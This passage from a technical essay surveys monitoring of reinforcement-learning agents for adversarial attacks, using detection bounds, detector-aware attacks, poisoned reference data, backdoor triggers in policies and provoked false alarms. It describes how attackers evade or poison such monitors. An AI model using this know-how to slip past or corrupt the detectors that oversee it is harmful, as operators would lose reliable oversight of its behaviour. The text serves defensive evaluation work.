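$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)}$$

For a divergence of 0.02 nats per episode, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore catch at most 15% of the attacked episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a tighter bound:

$$f\ln\frac{f}{t}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-t}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)$$

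With the same numbers, it lowers the limit from 15% to about 10.6%.

These limits hold for the best possible detector, which is designed with exact knowledge of how the attack changes the data. A Mahalanobis detector can do much worse. Suppose it receives one Gaussian feature vector per episode, and the attack shifts the features by 0.2 standard deviations in one direction, a divergence of 0.02 nats. A detector that tests only for a shift in that direction could catch 7.4% of attacked episodes at a 5% false-alarm rate. In 50 dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance also includes the ordinary variation in the other 49 directions, so its detection rate is barely above 5%.

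The divergences of independent episodes add up, so unless they are exactly zero, the operator can detect an attack more reliably by judging several episodes together. For ten attacked episodes, the total divergence is 0.2 nats, and the tighter bound allows a detection rate of up to 30% with the chance of a false alarm still at 5%. For a hundred episodes, it allows up to 90%. An adversary who needs only one bad decision is therefore much harder to catch than one who has to attack for weeks.

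An operator cannot know in advance how far a future attack's data will diverge from clean data, so they cannot use the bound to predict a detection rate. The bound is more useful as a reason to collect better evidence. If the adversary controls a car's camera but not its wheel-speed sensor, the images may look normal on their own but not match the wheel speeds. Adding a sensor that the adversary cannot reach increases the divergence, which raises the bound.

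### Activations contain no extra evidence

Moving from observations to activations cannot raise this limit. Take any rule that raises an alarm for certain features. The operator could get exactly the same alarms by listing every observation whose features satisfy the rule and checking observations against that list. A detector on the features is therefore always equivalent to some detector on the observations, which gives

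$$\mathrm{TV}(P_f,Q_f)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where P_f and Q_f are the distributions of the features for clean and attacked data. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, by which no calculation on data can make two distributions easier to tell apart in principle. The same inequality holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Activations can still make evidence of contamination easier to use, because a change barely visible in the pixels may produce a large shift in a few low-variance features. But if the network has discarded that evidence, the detector is at a disadvantage compared with one that uses the original images.

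### How hard detection is in principle

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack and withstanding it are nearly equivalent tasks if computing time is ignored. Many researchers have assumed that detection is much easier.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust to changes of size ε. It accepts the original image and classifies it correctly, and for every altered version within a distance ε it either gives the right answer or raises an alarm. We can then build a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust to changes of size ε/2:

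1. Run the detector on the received image, which someone may have altered by up to ε/2. If it accepts the image, use its answer.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of the received one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the received one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the received one, and so within ε of the original. Since the detector accepts that image, the answer for it must be correct.

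Tramèr's method for turning a robust detector into a robust classifier relies on a search that would take far too long to run. But he argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers, so an extraordinary result for a detector should surprise us as much as one for a classifier. He compared 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers of the time, and for 12 of them the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

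The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues is one of the 12 detectors. Its published results on CIFAR-10 imply at least 81% accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 20/255 of the brightness range. Such a detector would yield a classifier with 81% accuracy against changes of up to 10/255, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and then treated the detector as robust to all attacks.

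The same argument applies to an agent that chooses from a list of actions, if the "right answer" is the action the policy would choose for the unaltered observation. In Enduro, the classical distance was 99.4% accurate against one-step attacks that changed pixels by 0.05, so its false-alarm rate and its rate of missed attacks total 1.2%. If it did as well against every change of that size, a very slow version of the policy would keep its action on about 98.8% of frames under any change of up to 0.025. That limit is 25 times the change that was enough to make a Pong agent miss the ball. It is much more likely that a stronger attack would lower the detector's accuracy.

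Detection has a modest advantage, since a detector can be robust to changes twice as large as a classifier can. Results from certified methods, which have mathematical guarantees, closely match this ratio. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% accuracy against changes of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% against changes of 4/255. The theorem covers only alterations whose size is a proper distance between images, so it does not apply to a sticker measured by its area. It also does not apply to noise or faults, which nobody has optimized against the detector.

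### What staying typical costs the attacker

A detector can be useful even if an attacker can avoid it. To avoid it, the attacker has to change the action while keeping the features typical, and fewer alterations do both. *ODDR* (2023), which describes a defence against adversarial patches in images, reports that patches constrained to resemble the rest of the image no longer lowered the attacked network's accuracy.

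Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, measured this trade-off for Atari agents with a different detector. It does not ask whether an observation is far from normal ones. It tests how the policy's loss curves around the observation. Here J(s) is the loss that is low when the policy is confident in its preferred action. The detector takes a small step η based on the gradient of this loss and compares the actual loss with a straight-line prediction:

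$$\mathcal{L}(s)=J(s+\eta)-\big(J(s)+\nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\big)$$

The result is usually negative and varies little on clean observations, and it is clearly higher on attacked ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's explanation is that training adjusts the network's weights to suit all the observations the agent meets, whereas an attacker searches for a weak point close to one particular observation, and the loss tends to curve differently at such points. The calculation needs one gradient and two runs of the policy.

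The table gives the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack and for a version of it that takes the detector into account.

| Game | Unaware attack | Detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 91% | 65% |
| RoadRunner | 99% | 85% |
| Alien | 95% | 45% |
| Seaquest | 72% | 38% |
| Boxing | 86% | 71% |
| Pong | 85% | 71% |
| Robotank | 71% | 66% |

When the attacker knows of the detector, the detection rate falls from 86% to 63% on average. Attacks that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only attackers who would give up at most 10% of their effect on the agent's performance, so an attacker willing to do less damage might be caught less often.

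A Mahalanobis detector might do better or worse than this. Its score does not depend on the curvature of the loss, so Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's explanation for their detector's resistance does not apply to it.

The operator can also easily restrict the attacker by counting how often each action class occurs. Suppose a driving agent normally brakes in 10% of its observations, and an attacker hides every obstacle. Each observation looks normal, so the distance stays low, but the agent never brakes. If 1,000 correlated observations are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, this would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. To avoid this check as well, the attacker would have to let the agent brake about as often as usual.

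### Real scenes that mislead the policy

An adversary who can change only the physical scene gives the agent true observations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this case in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using games between two simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games. A blocker trained only to beat this particular runner won 86%, although it never stood up. It won because its strange posture affected the runner's policy. When Gleave and colleagues hid this blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it.

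They then recorded activations from the victims' policy networks, 128 at each of 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent, and fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to them, each with its own mean and covariance. This mixture is closely related to a model with one Gaussian per action class. The activations were least likely under the mixture when the opponent was adversarial. The robots' sensors were accurate throughout, so this result is evidence that a monitor on activations can respond to a real but misleading scene.

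A threshold strict enough to catch the adversarial opponent would probably also flag harmless opponents that were not used for the fit. Opponents that moved at random produced activations only slightly more likely than those the adversarial opponents produced, yet they won less than 1% of games in the blocking and sumo tasks. In the sumo game between humanoid robots, normal opponents that were not used for the fit produced activations as unlikely as random opponents did. Gleave and colleagues set no threshold and measured no false-alarm rate, and they did not train their opponents to keep the victim's activations normal.

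The runner succeeded when it could not see the adversarial blocker, which suggests that an agent could respond to an alarm by ignoring the part of the observation that the adversary controls. However, this makes the agent play worse against normal opponents. The normal blocker won 78% of games against the runner that could not see it.

### Poisoned reference data

An adversary who can add to the reference data can train the detector to accept the attack, and so does not need to hide the attack from it. A robust fit helps only while the added data stay below the fit's breakdown point in every action class. Added data that are a small share of all the reference data can still be a majority within one class.

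The training-time detector of Zhang and colleagues is especially vulnerable, because anyone who influences the observations it accepts also influences its next refit. An operator who compares each new fit only with the last one would miss a slow drift, whether natural or deliberate. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each of 50 directions raises the average squared distance by only 0.125, but repeating the same shift twenty times raises it by 50, doubling the average for clean observations.

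The operator should therefore keep the original reference data where the agent's data pipeline cannot overwrite them, and compare every new fit with the first one. A large difference may come from an attack or from a change in the policy, so a person should look at the new data before the detector continues using them. Recording the source of each observation also helps, because the operator can then remove everything from a compromised source and refit the model.

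### Triggers hidden in the policy

Many users obtain a trained policy from someone else. A dishonest supplier, or an employee with access to the training, can put a backdoor in it. The policy then behaves normally until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in its observations, and then it behaves harmfully. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, assume that the user has the network and an untampered environment but knows nothing about the trigger and lacks the resources to retrain the policy. The user can therefore record clean reference data, but has to compute the features with a network that the adversary has shaped.

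They first tested a defence that cleans each observation before the policy receives it. The defence finds the directions in which clean observations vary and removes everything outside them, much as principal component analysis would. In Breakout, it removed a conspicuous white square that served as the trigger. It failed against a trigger that looked like an ordinary part of the game, because that trigger lay within the directions the defence keeps.

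Vyas and colleagues then looked for such inconspicuous triggers in the activations of an agent that crosses a small grid containing lava. They recorded the usual range of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes. Their detector raises an alarm when too many activations in an episode fall outside this range. With the range set from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, it caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and flagged 3% of the clean ones.

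The data-processing inequality still holds here, since the trigger is visible in the observation, but the defender does not know which detail to look for. A policy that has learned to react to the trigger may turn that small detail into a large change in its activations. This is a reason to monitor the activations even when the observations look normal.

There are two reasons to expect less than 92% in practice. First, that figure is the best result from the 720 combinations Vyas and colleagues tried (nine ranges with 80 alarm levels each), and a user who has never seen the trigger could not choose the combination this way. Second, they did not test a backdoor designed to keep the activations normal. Someone who controls the training is better able to do this than someone who can only alter observations. Their detector treats each neuron separately, so it is unclear whether the Mahalanobis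 distance would have done better.

### Provoked false alarms

Some adversaries want to set off the alarm. If every alarm stops a delivery robot, a competitor can stop the robot by showing it something strange, which is much easier than controlling what it does. Random opponents in the robot games produced unusual activations without being designed to. The harm in such cases comes from the response to the alarm, since the agent could have carried on safely.

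Suppose an agent normally earns a reward of 100, and the worst attack reduces this to 20. With a detector in place, an attacker who avoids alarms can reduce it only to 70. If an alarm hands control to a simpler controller that earns 50, the attacker does best by provoking alarms, and the detector raises the agent's worst-case reward from 20 to 50. If an alarm instead stops the agent and the reward is 0, the worst case falls to 0, and the agent would be safer from this adversary without the detector.

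Raising the threshold makes false alarms harder to provoke, but it also makes attacks easier to hide. Making the response to an alarm less disruptive is usually better. The operator can slow the agent down before stopping it, or consult a sensor that the adversary cannot reach. Where stopping is the only safe response, the operator should work out in advance how much disruption would result if the alarm sounded all day.

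### What a credible test must include

A test should begin with a written description of what the adversary can change, by how much, and what they know. It is safest to assume that they know the policy, the detector and its threshold. The attack then has to target the whole system, including the response to an alarm. The main result should be the reward that the agent loses, because you can't tell from a detection rate alone whether the missed attacks did any harm.

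Testing a detector against a single detector-aware attack is not enough. Before settling on the attack in their main results, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried another that reduced an older detector's detection rate to about 1%. Their own detector still caught between 86% and 99% of these attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. If they had stopped there, they would have missed the much lower rates that the other attack produced. An evaluation should report the lowest detection rate that any of the attacks achieved, ideally for several levels of damage.

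The tester also has to check that the attacks are strong enough. Tramèr describes a detector for handwritten digits that reportedly caught at least 95% of detector-aware attacks, with a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. The attacker was allowed to change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. That is enough freedom to defeat any detector, so the result only shows that the attack was weak. For an agent, the tester can run the same check by allowing changes large enough to turn one ordinary frame into another. A detector that scores single frames should then flag attacked frames no more often than it flags clean ones.

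Results should include the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, with the false-alarm rate measured on clean data not used for fitting or calibration. An AUROC is not a substitute, and Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose only published result was an AUROC. If the highest 5% of clean scores lie above every attacked score and all other clean scores lie below them, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector detects no attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

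Designers should also test a detector on policies they did not use to build it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a defence that looks for backdoors at every time step, and tests it only on policies that were not used to train it. The tests cover triggers in images and in an opponent's behaviour. The operator has to fit a Mahalanobis detector anew to each policy, so the equivalent test is to repeat the whole procedure on several independently trained agents.

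The test has to include attempts to poison the reference data and to provoke alarms, if the adversary could do either. The operator has to repeat the test after every change to the policy, the detector or the response. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had.
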